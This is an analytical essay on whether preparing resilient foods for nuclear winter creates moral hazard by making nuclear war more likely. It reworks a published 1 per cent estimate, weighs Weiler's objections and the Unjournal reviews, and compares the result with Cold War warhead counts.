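# Moral hazard in catastrophe interventions: what evidence can settle and what prior beliefs decide

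## What moral hazard is and when it would outweigh the benefit

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or to do less to prevent a harm, because something has made the consequences of that harm less severe. The term comes from insurance, where a typical case is a building owner who decides against an expensive sprinkler system because the building is insured against fire. Economists and lawyers have since applied it to health care, welfare, banking and disaster relief. In work on global catastrophes, the worry is that preparing for a disaster makes people less careful to avoid it.

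Planning to feed people after a nuclear war might create moral hazard by making that war more likely. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, and harvests could fail worldwide, which researchers call nuclear winter. Hunger might then kill far more people than the bombs, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. One response is to plan resilient foods, which people can produce with little sunlight. In the discussion of *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), Sarah Weiler feared that such plans might make war more likely and thought present research methods could not measure the size of the effect, while David Denkenberger, who works on resilient foods, put the loss at about 1 per cent of the plan's benefit.

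Almost any protection probably changes somebody's behaviour a little, so showing that some effect exists would not decide much. Whether the change is large enough to cancel the benefit depends as much on the size of the benefit as on the size of the change.

### From fire insurance to public policy

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to the American fire insurance trade; the earliest use Baker found is in a guide first published in 1862. Insurers then applied it to both people and situations. In its 1867 guide, the insurer Aetna told agents to ask whether an applicant was quarrelsome, short of money or new in town, and never to write a policy under which the owner would profit from a fire. Insurers believed they could keep moral hazard out by turning away bad characters and limiting temptation.

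Economists, beginning with Kenneth Arrow in the 1960s, stopped treating moral hazard as a matter of character. In their models, even an honest person takes less care once somebody else pays for the loss, so all insurance makes losses more frequent or more costly. If welfare is insurance against having no income, and workers' compensation is insurance against injury, the same reasoning applies to them. Baker objects to the political conclusion that commentators drew from this, that giving less help would reduce poverty and injuries.

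Baker's objections also apply to catastrophes. The economists' model assumes that money fully makes up for the loss, that the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and that insurers and other institutions do nothing to limit moral hazard. The further a case is from those assumptions, the worse the model predicts. Baker finds in the empirical literature that insurance affects what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. For example, people with health cover see the doctor more often, but they may not fall ill more often. A plan for resilient foods would not fully compensate a government for a catastrophe, because emergency food cannot make up for burnt cities and dead citizens. That is a reason to expect the plan to create little moral hazard, but it is not a measurement of the effect.

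Strictly speaking, such cases have no insurer. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) make this point about climate policy in *Green Moral Hazards*. They argue that often no higher authority shields anyone from the consequences of their actions, and suggest that "moral hazard" may be the wrong name. The term is still used, and it now covers several mechanisms that have little in common beyond their result.

### How protection could raise the danger

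One mechanism is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, as when a driver wearing a seat belt goes faster. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), a report on less harmful tobacco products, treats total harm as the harm per use, times the amount each user consumes, times the number of users. A less toxic cigarette lowers the harm per use, but it may also lead smokers to smoke more, tempt non-smokers to start and give others less reason to quit. These responses depend on beliefs about danger, so a protection that nobody notices should produce none. The same report cites road safety research that found no measurable change in driving when drivers were largely unaware of the safety measure. It is hard to see who would compensate in this way in the nuclear case, because the people whom resilient foods would save are mostly not the people who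 decide on war.

Governments do decide whether to go to war, and they might neglect prevention. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1995) gives the example of a company in a similar position, which owns a contaminated site. Cleaning it up costs a certain 100. Leaving it alone carries a 20 per cent chance of a leak that costs 1,000, an expected cost of 200, so an uninsured company should clean up. If an insurance policy leaves the company to pay only the first 200 of any loss and a tenth of the rest, a leak would cost the company 280, and the expected cost of doing nothing falls to 56. The company therefore leaves the waste where it is, risking a leak that costs 1,000 to avoid a cleanup that costs 100.

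A state usually has no outside insurer, but it can still create moral hazard for itself. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer and stockpile food to make them bearable. If floods come every second year, the island must put aside a full ration in each dry year. If dikes cut the floods to one year in eleven, it needs to put aside only a tenth of a ration in each of the ten dry years. But if the stockpile lets the islanders live as well in wet years as in dry ones, and the officials in charge of dikes ignore how much food must be put aside, those officials will see no gain in having fewer floods and will build nothing. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, because the island itself bears the loss, which results from poor coordination. Their extreme result, no prevention at all, requires complete cover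 at a fair price. Cover against nuclear war is nowhere near that, though it could still reduce prevention to a lesser degree.

Weiler's main concern is that protection, or even talk of it, might weaken the norms that hold governments back, which would be a normative adverse effect. The norm in question is the nuclear taboo, the rule against using nuclear weapons in war. Weiler argues that leaders refrain from nuclear attack partly because of the taboo, and that the way authoritative people, including policy researchers, talk about nuclear war strengthens or weakens it. Research that treats some nuclear wars as minor next to the worst ones could therefore make a first strike more likely. Preparation might add to this effect if it made escalation seem less frightening. The argument is hard to test because it doesn't require anyone to calculate that war has become less destructive. Weiler also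 fears a general moral numbing, but admits being unable to say how large or likely that effect is.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, note that a sea wall might make people feel free to emit more carbon, but might also make climate change feel more real to them and lead them to emit less. Similarly, a government that published rationing plans for a ten-year winter could make its voters either less concerned about preventing one or more so.

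### Evidence and prior beliefs

People come to such a question with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. For example, someone who believes that leaders in a crisis think only about their own country's survival will find it very unlikely that a food plan would raise the yearly chance of nuclear war by more than a tenth. It will seem less unlikely to someone who believes that shared horror of nuclear war has kept the peace since 1945. Neither has any data on food plans, so both are relying on worldview priors, which rest on general beliefs about how people, states and societies behave.

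Data can change beliefs about the size of moral hazard only if that size is identified, meaning that enough data of the available kind would let us distinguish it from other sizes. The effect of health insurance on people's habits can be identified this way. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned people to pay different shares of their medical costs, so a difference in habits between the groups would have been evidence that insurance affected them. Rates of smoking and obesity did not differ.

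Researchers cannot randomly assign food plans to many worlds and compare how often war occurs. If wars became more frequent after a plan was adopted, many other things would also have changed, and a longer record would not separate their effects from the plan's. Data are also scarce. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent, the probability of ten years without one is 90.4 per cent. If a plan raised the yearly chance to 1.1 per cent, that probability would be 89.5 per cent, so another peaceful decade would barely favour one figure over the other.

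A rough estimate from approximate inputs, often called a back-of-the-envelope calculation or BOTEC, is still possible. Denkenberger's 1 per cent is an example. Such an estimate cannot make up for a lack of identification, but it shows which inputs the answer depends on, so a critic can challenge those instead of the conclusion.

### The break-even point

Some of the question yields to algebra before anyone has to estimate behaviour. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe over some period and *D* the damage it would do. Expected damage is then *pD*. An intervention cuts the damage by a share *r* and, through any of the mechanisms above, raises the probability by a share *h*. The rise is relative: an *h* of 10 per cent turns a 1 per cent chance into 1.1 per cent, not 11 per cent. Expected damage becomes

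*p*(1 + *h*) × *D*(1 − *r*).

The intervention does net harm if this is more than *pD*. Both *p* and *D* cancel, which leaves

(1 + *h*)(1 − *r*) > 1, or equivalently *h* > *r*/(1 − *r*).

The break-even point, where the adverse effect cancels the benefit, is *r*/(1 − *r*). It does not depend on *p*, which is useful because people disagree widely about how likely a nuclear war is.

The same quantities give the offset, which is the share of the direct benefit that the change in behaviour cancels. If behaviour did not change, the intervention would reduce expected damage by *rpD*. The added probability of catastrophe increases expected damage by *hp* × *D*(1 − *r*), because the intervention also reduces the damage from the extra catastrophes. Dividing the increase by the reduction gives an offset of *h*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and an offset above 100 per cent means net harm.

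| Share of damage prevented (*r*) | Break-even rise in probability | Offset if probability rises by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 900 per cent | about 1 per cent |

The same 10 per cent rise in probability cancels almost all the benefit of a weak intervention but little of the benefit of a strong one. A plan that prevented nine-tenths of the damage would do net harm only if it made the catastrophe more than ten times as likely. So even someone who doubts that the rise in probability, *h*, can be measured may be able to rule out net harm if good evidence shows that the share of damage prevented, *r*, is high.

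Health researchers use the same relation. *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting* defines the net protective effect of circumcision as 1 − (1 − protective effect) × (1 + risk compensation), which is zero at the break-even point. If circumcision cut a man's risk by 60 per cent, his exposure would have to rise to more than two and a half times its original level before his overall risk increased.

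The two inputs are linked, though, because the benefit depends on how well the protection works and the change in behaviour depends on how well people think it works. Suppose leaders believed that a food plan would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from a war, and this made war 20 per cent more likely. If they were right, the added risk of war would offset about 2 per cent of the plan's benefit. If the plan prevented only 10 per cent of the damage, the added risk would offset 180 per cent of the benefit, and the world would be worse off for having the plan. Weiler's fear that preparation gives a false sense of safety is therefore serious, and it counts most against plans that their backers oversell.

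The value of *h* can also change with the policies that accompany an intervention. Jebari and colleagues point out that an insurer can do little beyond setting the terms of a policy, whereas a government can add other measures to counter the behaviour it fears. A food plan that came with arms reductions might have a different *h* from the same plan alone. They argue that, for this reason, showing that an intervention creates a moral hazard does not settle whether to pursue it.

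### Uncounted harms and unprotected people

The formula's result depends on which damage is counted. Food can prevent famine deaths but not deaths from blast and fire. Suppose a plan would prevent 90 per cent of the famine deaths. If famine accounts for nine-tenths of all deaths, *r* for the whole war is 81 per cent, and a 10 per cent rise in probability gives an offset of about 2 per cent. If famine accounts for half, *r* falls to 45 per cent and the offset rises to about 12 per cent. Weiler also lists consequences other than deaths from even a single nuclear attack, including a broken nuclear taboo, deeper mistrust between states and faster arms races. Each added war would bring these harms, and emergency food would do little to reduce them.

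The formula also adds everyone together, so it can hide harm to one group. Circumcision directly reduces a man's own risk of HIV, but his partners share the risk if he becomes careless. In the simulations of *Understanding the Impact of Male Circumcision Interventions on the Spread of HIV*, infections among women could rise once circumcised men became about 60 per cent less likely to use condoms with casual partners, even though new infections in the whole population still fell by about 16 per cent. If condom use dropped by 90 per cent, new infections among women could rise by 40 per cent.

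Riskier behaviour can also spread to people whose protection has not changed. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models a programme that would avert 11,200 infections. Many men in the country already have some form of foreskin cut, and if all men with cuts, old or new, used condoms 10 per cent less, the programme would instead add 4,120 infections. Similarly, a nuclear food plan would not protect people who would die in the first hour of the war. For them, *r* and the break-even point are both zero, so any rise in the probability of war is a pure loss.

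Whether it is acceptable to put that loss on them is a moral question. The economist Mark Pauly wrote in 1968 that moral hazard has little to do with morality, and the philosopher Benjamin Hale later argued that it is morally neutral because it need not involve deception, cheating or stealing. Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, agrees that it need not involve these but denies that this makes it neutral. Braynen argues that moral hazard shifts costs from one person to another, and that anyone who takes individual responsibility seriously must hold that such a shift needs a justification. Braynen compares it to power, which may or may not be legitimate but always raises the question of whether it is.

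The transfer is often easy to justify, since the two parties may have agreed to it knowing what it involved. Even then, someone can have a complaint. Braynen imagines two honest phone insurers who price their policies for 4 breakages in 100, see 8 in 100 once customers relax, and go out of business. Careful customers also have a complaint, because an insurer that cannot tell them from careless ones charges them for the careless customers' extra breakages. In other cases, the cover is meant to allow more risk-taking. If poor families let their children play school sports only when the children have medical insurance, and every child has a right to play, then justice requires accepting the risk of more injuries.

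The argument from agreement fails in the nuclear case, because the residents of a target city never consented to a higher chance of war in exchange for other people's food. The argument from school sports fits better. People in countries outside the war have a strong claim not to starve because of it, and meeting that claim may justify imposing a small added risk on others. The break-even formula can't settle how small that risk would have to be, because it counts a death averted in one country as cancelling a death caused in another.

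## Backup food for nuclear winter: a 1 per cent estimate and its rejection

Advocates of backup food have answered the moral hazard objection several times, changing their argument more than their conclusion. They first called the effect small, later put a number on it, and only then published a calculation. Weiler rejected the calculation outright. Reworking it shows that 1 per cent is too low even under the calculation's own assumptions. The error would hardly matter for a food plan that worked very well, but it could decide whether a plan that worked badly did good or harm.

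### From a judgement to a number

In an early paper, advocates of backup food gave no figure for moral hazard. They relied on a plausibility argument, in which they judged how large the effect could be from how it would have to work, without measuring it. They pointed out that people already knew about nuclear winter, yet the nuclear powers had enough weapons to cause one. People also knew about climate change and had done little to stop it. If fear had produced so little prevention, they argued, reducing the fear could not reduce prevention much. A backup plan would also help after a supervolcanic eruption, which nobody can prevent. They thought moral hazard might be important only for what they called super organisms.

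The argument does not rule out that arsenals, though they stayed dangerously large, would have been larger if nobody had feared nuclear winter. The advocates themselves cited Mikhail Gorbachev, who named nuclear winter studies as one reason for cutting Soviet arsenals, so they accepted that the fear had some effect.

Denkenberger's 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, compares spending on backup foods with spending on making advanced AI safe, already a high priority for funders of work on such risks. It uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from a range and reports the spread of results. Denkenberger assumed that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of food preparation by an average of 4 per cent in a full-scale nuclear war. For smaller disasters that cut world food production by about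 10 per cent, the assumed average was 2 per cent, because some of these are caused by volcanoes or bad weather rather than war.

The 4 per cent figure again rested on plausibility. Leaders in a crisis would probably not think much about non-target countries, but governments that knew of a backup plan might keep more weapons. These reasons don't support 4 per cent over 1 or 15 per cent. Denkenberger also suggested that the moral hazard term could cover a public relations disaster that hurt the field, which is a different kind of harm.

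### The calculation of 2022

The published calculation came four years later. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, consider whether awareness of a food plan would make nuclear war more likely or more intense. They set the likelihood of war aside, for the reason Denkenberger had given in 2018. That leaves the intensity of a war, which they estimate from the last years of the Cold War:

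1. After scientists warned of nuclear winter, and while the Cold War still lasted, nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent. Denkenberger and colleagues leave out later cuts, which they think came mainly from better relations.
2. The least useful warheads are those aimed at places with fewer people and less to burn. Losing a fifth of the warheads therefore lowered the potential damage by less than a fifth, perhaps by 10 per cent.
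3. The number of deaths that people expected from a nuclear war rose from hundreds of millions to billions. This is roughly a tenfold increase, which they write as 1,000 per cent.
4. Dividing 10 by 1,000 gives an elasticity of 0.01. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another, so each extra 1 per cent of expected deaths lowered potential damage by 0.01 per cent.
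5. They conclude that moral hazard would cost a food plan 1 per cent of its benefit.

They then ran two versions of the model, neither of which has an average of 1 per cent. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the S model, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Sandberg, who works on existential risks, chose the inputs for the E model. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

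| Loss of benefit from moral hazard | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 1 to 10 per cent (mean 4) | 0.1 to 1 per cent (mean 0.4) |
| 10 per cent fall in food production | 0.5 to 5 per cent (mean 2) | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent (mean 0.04) |

The S model's figure is higher to allow for uncertainty about the calculation itself. The E model's figure is lower because the Soviet Union was going bankrupt and would have cut some weapons anyway. Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but nothing determines how large they should be, and together they leave a tenfold gap between the estimates of two people who started from the same history.

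The S model's averages of 4 and 2 per cent are the same as those in the 2018 post, so they predate the calculation's publication. They did not come from the survey either, which asked researchers six questions about the harm from catastrophes and how much preparation would reduce it, but none about moral hazard.

Both ranges are lognormal distributions, which stretch further upwards than downwards, but not far enough to include much of what Weiler fears. With a range of 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that moral hazard cancels the whole benefit is less than one in a million, and in the E model it is practically zero. Anyone who accepts these inputs has therefore ruled out net harm before running the model.

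### Reworking the arithmetic

The calculation misuses the elasticity by applying it to percentage changes from different starting points. A tenfold rise in fear is an increase of 900 per cent, but reversing it is a decrease of only 90 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.01, a plan that removed all the added fear would therefore raise potential damage by 0.9 per cent, which undoes only about a tenth of the 10 per cent reduction that the calculation attributed to that fear. Removing the fear should undo the whole reduction.

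Logarithms avoid this problem, since they treat a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall as changes of the same size. Potential damage fell to 0.9 of its earlier level while expected deaths rose to 10 times theirs, which gives

ln(0.9) / ln(10) = −0.105 / 2.303 ≈ −0.046.

The elasticity is thus about 0.046 in absolute value, more than four times the published figure. Undoing the full reduction would raise potential damage by 11 per cent (a factor of 1/0.9).

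The final step, from elasticity to lost benefit, also needs correcting. If a war does 1 per cent more damage, a food plan loses less than 1 per cent of its benefit, because the plan also protects people from most of the extra damage. The offset formula from the previous section accounts for this if *h* stands for the rise in potential damage instead of the rise in the probability of war.

In the earlier example, famine causes nine-tenths of the deaths in a war, which fits the tenfold rise in expected deaths, and the plan averts 81 per cent of all deaths. Of every 100 people who would die without the plan, 19 would still die. If governments then rebuilt their arsenals and undid the whole 10 per cent reduction in damage, 21.1 people would die instead of 19. The plan would lose 2.1 of the 81 lives it saved, or about 2.6 per cent of its benefit. Correcting the elasticity raises the estimate and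 correcting the last step lowers it again, so the result is not far from the original 1 per cent.

If arsenals stayed as they were, war would have to become 5.3 times as likely before the same plan caused more deaths than it prevented, or 4.7 times as likely if arsenals grew back as well.

These reassuring figures depend on a plan that feeds almost everyone. Denkenberger and colleagues think this is technically possible, but they do not assume in their model that it will happen. They expect about $100 million of planning and research to avert, on average, 30 per cent of a nuclear war's long-term harm in the S model and 20 per cent in the E model. If long-term harm is proportional to deaths, the same formula applies.

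| Share of harm averted | Offset if governments undo the whole reduction in damage | Offset if fear falls only as much as the harm does | Break-even probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 5.3 times as high |
| 30 per cent | 26 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 1.4 times as high |
| 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 4.1 per cent | 1.25 times as high |
| 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 4.3 per cent | 1.1 times as high |

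If the plan prevents 10 per cent of the harm and governments respond by rebuilding their arsenals, it achieves nothing, because the larger arsenals add back the harm it prevented. This is a harsh assumption, though, because governments would have to stop fearing nuclear winter altogether in response to a plan that prevented only a tenth of the harm.

The offsets in the third column come from assuming that governments judge the plan correctly. The number of deaths they expect then falls by as much as the plan really lowers it, and they respond with an elasticity of 0.046. The offset stays below 5 per cent however good or bad the plan is. The plan would do net harm only if the elasticity were above 1, more than twenty times the estimate. If expected deaths halved, governments would have to more than double the damage they were prepared to risk.

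So the S model's average of 4 per cent is a fair figure for this one response if governments are not misled, even though the published derivation does not support it. Sandberg's 0.4 per cent is harder to defend, because for a plan that averts 20 per cent of the harm it would be right only if fear of nuclear winter explained about a tenth of the reduction in damage. The Soviet Union's finances may well have mattered enough for that to be true, but Denkenberger and colleagues offer no evidence that they did.

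### Weiler's objections

Denkenberger quoted the calculation in the discussion of *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, and Weiler replied that calculations like this were neither feasible nor useful. She could not imagine any argument or evidence that would do much to remove her worry. She said this was because nobody has the means to find out, not because she refused to change her mind. A calculation cannot refute that claim, because it is about what anyone can know. Her objections to particular steps in the calculation are easier to assess.

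She sees no strong reason to credit nuclear winter research with the 20 per cent cut in arsenals. This is a good historical objection to the calculation, but it mostly strengthens the case for the food plan. Denkenberger and colleagues credited the research with the entire cut. If money troubles or diplomacy produced part of it, fear of nuclear winter produced less of it, and a food plan has less to undo. Sandberg used the same doubt to lower the estimate.

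The objection would support the opposite conclusion if governments had been on course to build more weapons and fear had stopped them. Weiler raises this problem when she says that nobody has a defensible basis for guessing how the cuts would have differed if governments had prepared for nuclear winter in the 1980s. The records only show how arsenals changed when people knew about nuclear winter and had no food plan. They can't show how arsenals would have changed if nobody had heard of nuclear winter, let alone if people had known about both the danger and the remedy.

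We can at least ask how wrong the estimate would have to be for a food plan to do more harm than good. Suppose fear had halved the potential damage, rather than cutting it by a tenth, and a food plan removed that entire effect. Potential damage would double. A plan that averted 81 per cent of the harm would lose 23 per cent of its benefit and still be well worth having. If a plan averted 30 per cent, the offset would be 233 per cent of its benefit, and the plan would leave the world much worse off.

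In the 2022 calculation, cutting warheads by 20 per cent lowered damage by only 10 per cent, because each extra warhead adds less damage than the last. If this pattern held for much larger changes, which is a bold extrapolation, reaching the break-even point of 5.3 times the potential damage would take more than thirty times as many warheads. It is very hard to believe that a food plan could lead to that. Cancelling the benefit of a plan that averts 30 per cent of the harm would take about twice as many. Food research seems unlikely to cause a doubling, but someone who thinks arms races are self-reinforcing might not rule it out. The arithmetic therefore answers the objection only for a very good plan.

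Weiler also objects to leaving out the probability of war. She does not think it legitimate to claim that fear of nuclear winter has no effect on leaders in a crisis. It might influence them consciously, or unconsciously through norms such as the nuclear taboo. She has no basis for estimating how strong this effect is, or how much a food plan would weaken it.

This objection is serious. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that leaders would not think much about people in other countries, but a nuclear winter would also starve people in the country that attacked first. In the 2018 post, Denkenberger mentions co-authoring a paper that argued that using more than 100 nuclear weapons would do an attacker unacceptable environmental harm even if nobody struck back. A leader who believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, and a good food plan would weaken that reason even if the leader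 cared nothing for foreigners.

How much moral hazard food preparation creates depends on how wars start. The S model counts only inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country attacks because it wrongly believes that it is under attack. A leader who thinks missiles are already on their way is unlikely to be swayed by the state of the country's food research. Fear of famine is more likely to deter a leader who is considering a deliberate first strike or deciding whether to escalate a smaller war. Denkenberger and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of the S model to avoid exaggerating the benefits of food preparation. But the omission also understates the moral hazard, because it excludes the wars that a food plan is most likely to encourage.

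Data on the size of arsenals cannot fill this gap, because leaders could become readier to use their weapons while arsenals stayed the same. A plan that averted 81 per cent of the harm would do net harm only if it made war more than five times as likely, which would be an extraordinary effect for a policy that few leaders would have in mind during a crisis. If the plan averted the 20 or 30 per cent expected under the model, a rise of a quarter or somewhat under a half, respectively, would be enough to cancel the benefit. No evidence in the article contradicts either view of whether a rise of that size is likely.

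The calculation also leaves out the weakening of norms, which is what Weiler worries about most. She adds that people with an interest in keeping the present nuclear system could misuse talk of preparedness. Both could happen without governments building more warheads, so an elasticity based on warheads cannot measure them. Denkenberger's estimate may be about right for arsenals and still miss most of the effect, if most of it comes from weakened norms. It may also miss nothing important, and the calculation cannot show which is the case.

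### What Weiler conceded

Weiler generally distrusts cost-effectiveness estimates for complicated social systems, because the analyst has to identify all the important consequences and give each a value and a probability. She also worries that counting a few direct effects distracts people from looking for indirect ones. But she accepts that an estimate can be informative when its result is very stark and holds up under changes to the inputs. She thought the work on resilient foods met both conditions, and took it as an argument for these foods.

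Weiler also conceded that the problem was tractable. Denkenberger had pointed out that before 2014 the main idea for surviving a nuclear winter was to store food, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Since then, a few million dollars of research had produced estimates that resilient foods could feed everyone and that most people could afford them. Weiler accepted this, at least for the United States, but replied that food is only one of the things that would go wrong after a nuclear attack. She said that no comparable research shows how to prepare for the others, and that people may not have thought of many of them yet. She concluded that preventing the attack should still come first.

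She concedes that a result can be stark enough to count despite deep uncertainty. By that standard, a plan that does good unless war becomes five times as likely should count for something, even without an estimate of how much likelier war would be. She might still be unpersuaded, since a person who believes that the taboo is most of what prevents nuclear war, and that it is fragile, may find a fivefold rise possible. But that belief is much stronger than the one she defends, which is that the size of the effect is unknown.

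### Preparing for disasters in general

Staff of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation that researches resilient foods, gave arguments that did not depend on the 1 per cent estimate. One of them, Aron, argued in the same discussion that preparing for nuclear winter is useful in other disasters. Supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts could also block the sun, and extreme weather could ruin harvests on several continents in the same year. Knowing how to build greenhouses quickly would help in any of these. Denkenberger made the same point and compared resilience to seat belts, which save lives even if some drivers become less careful.

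This reply has some force, because a government cannot make a volcano erupt by being careless, so a food plan brings benefits there without moral hazard. How much this helps depends on which model one believes. In the S model, smaller food shortages contribute about as much to the value of resilient foods as full-scale nuclear war does. If none of those shortages involved any moral hazard, moral hazard could offset up to 200 per cent of the plan's benefit in the nuclear case before the plan did net harm overall. For a plan that averts 30 per cent of the harm of a nuclear war, the break-even rise in the probability of war would double from 43 to 86 per cent. The true margin is smaller, however, because some of the shortages would come from regional nuclear wars. In the E model, the smaller shortages contribute only about a hundredth as much as full-scale nuclear war does, so they barely raise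 the break-even point.

Weiler found this line of argument harder to dismiss than the calculation. She had co-authored a post in favour of general resilience a few months before, and she still thought it valuable for societies to have slack in their food supply and other basic systems. She was less worried about preparation if its supporters described it as protection against many dangers, because this would not suggest that preparation had made nuclear war tolerable. But she said she could not reconcile her support for resilience with her fear of moral hazard. Her position suggests that the same greenhouses could be harmless or dangerous depending on what governments say they are for, and no estimate based on expected deaths can represent that difference.

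She and the ALLFED staff also disagreed about whether preparation takes resources away from prevention. Aron argued that the two need different people, since engineers work on food supplies and policy scholars work on avoiding war, and that they compete mainly for money. Weiler answered that both need policy experts and activists, so people who took up preparation might spend less time on prevention. That would be a real drawback, but it would not be moral hazard in the usual sense, because it does not depend on anyone feeling safer.

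They also disagreed about what to do when nobody knows which approach will work. Aron saw uncertainty as a reason to support a wide range of measures, especially those that few people were working on. Aron guessed that at least 100 times as many people worked on preventing nuclear war as on preparing for its worst effects. Weiler thought this was probably true and was glad of it, because she suspected that preparation might do more harm than good. Spreading money across many projects is sensible when nobody knows which will succeed, but that is no reason to fund one that may be harmful.

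### What the reviewers examined

The Unjournal, which commissions experts to evaluate research publicly, chose the 2022 article as the first paper it would assess (david_reinstein, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, 2023). Three reviewers gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, and none of them mentioned the moral hazard term in their evaluations.

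This silence should not count as approval. The reviewers were a cost-effectiveness analyst, a specialist in probability and expert judgement, and a political scientist who studies science policy, so none had been chosen for knowledge of nuclear strategy. The term also has very little influence on the results, so a reviewer checking the inputs that drive the conclusion would have had little reason to examine it. Raising it from its average of 4 per cent to the top of its range, 10 per cent, would lower the benefit by about 6 per cent, in a model whose low and high results differ by a factor of 1,000.

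Their criticisms of the model still bear on moral hazard. The article's sensitivity analysis looks for the smallest set of pessimistic inputs that would make AI safety the better investment, where "pessimistic" means at the unfavourable end of the model's own range. Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1*, objected that this hides a great deal of uncertainty, because the ranges might be wrong. For example, the pessimistic end for moral hazard is a loss of 10 per cent, a limit that anyone who shares Weiler's concern would dispute.

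Bates also doubted the estimate of how much harm the plan would avert, which the recalculation shows is the more important number. He found it absurd on its face that $86 million could remove around 40 per cent of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, and he thought the model took for granted that food distribution systems would survive. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the same money buys less protection, the plan moves down the table, towards the rows where a modest response from governments could cancel its benefit.

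The model's structure received less scrutiny than its inputs. Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, asked how the researchers knew that the structure was robust, since they had apparently not tested any alternatives. The researchers replied that an earlier version had considered only the collapse of civilisation, and that the new one included more ways for a catastrophe to affect the future. This broadened the model's treatment of the benefits, but moral hazard remained a single percentage deducted at the end. The model did not link that percentage to the likelihood of war or to the plan's effectiveness, even though both the benefit and the size of the offset depend on how effective the plan is.

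Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, was more forgiving. He largely agreed that such an analysis could not resolve the deepest uncertainties about the far future, but he wanted the researchers to name more of them so that later work could reduce some. He also warned that a policymaker might mistake a figure such as 84 per cent confidence for a frequency observed in experiments, when it came from a chain of models and expert opinions. Readers could likewise mistake the 1 per cent estimate for a measurement if they see it without its explanation.

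Denkenberger and colleagues called uncertainty about theory the largest source of doubt in their analysis and invited readers with very different priors to put in their own numbers. But they left out cases in which an intervention does net harm, arguing that such cases are unlikely and could affect AI safety work just as much. Bates pointed out that the analysis could then miss harm from resilient foods, because they might still look better than an even worse alternative. He wanted them compared with doing nothing. In their response, Denkenberger and colleagues instead compared resilient foods with a large funder's standard for cost-effectiveness, using a benefit figure that cannot be negative in their model.

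## Whether fear of nuclear winter has restrained nuclear decisions

A food plan could make governments more reckless only if fear of famine had been restraining them. The 1 per cent estimate assumes that it had, and that this fear reduced nuclear arsenals by 20 per cent. Arsenals did shrink, but later than would be expected if the fear were the cause, and historians have found little evidence that anyone cut them because of the climate. Surveys provide cleaner evidence that the fear matters, but the effect is small and the respondents do not command nuclear weapons.

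### The arsenals from 1983 to 1991

Carl Sagan and four other American scientists published the first full study of nuclear winter in December 1983. If the study frightened governments into disarming, the number of warheads should have begun to fall within a few years.

The American figures in the table below are official counts that the Defense Department released in 2010. Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* quotes some of them. The Soviet figures are based on estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Those estimates jump from about 39,200 in 1985 to 45,000 in 1986, apparently because they start to include retired warheads that had not yet been dismantled. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* puts the number of these retired warheads at 4,277 in 1986 and 5,394 in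 1991, and the table leaves them out. All figures in the table are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 23,300 | 35,800 | 59,100 |
| 1984 | 23,500 | 37,400 | 60,900 |
| 1985 | 23,400 | 39,200 | 62,600 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,700 | 64,000 |
| 1987 | 23,600 | 38,900 | 62,400 |
| 1988 | 23,200 | 37,300 | 60,500 |
| 1989 | 22,200 | 35,800 | 58,000 |
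| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,500 | 54,900 |
| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,600 | 48,600 |

The Soviet stockpile kept growing for about three years after the 1983 warning about nuclear winter, and the American one hardly changed until 1989. That year, when the Berlin Wall fell, the two countries together had about 2 per cent fewer warheads than in 1983. By the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union was dissolving, they had roughly 20 per cent fewer than in 1983. The combined total fell by more than a tenth in 1991 alone.

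The delay does not rule out fear of nuclear winter as a cause. Governments plan warhead production years ahead, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who agreed to the cuts, came to power only in March 1985. It may also be fairer to compare the arsenals with what they were on course to become. The Soviet stockpile had been growing by about 1,700 warheads a year. If it had kept growing at that rate until 1989, the combined total would have been about 69,000. The actual total was 16 per cent lower. The cut to be explained by 1989 could therefore be 2 per cent or 16 per cent, depending on whether the arsenals are compared with their earlier size or with what they would have become, which nobody can observe.

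Arsenals can also shrink substantially without the influence of climate science. The US stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen by about a quarter by 1983.

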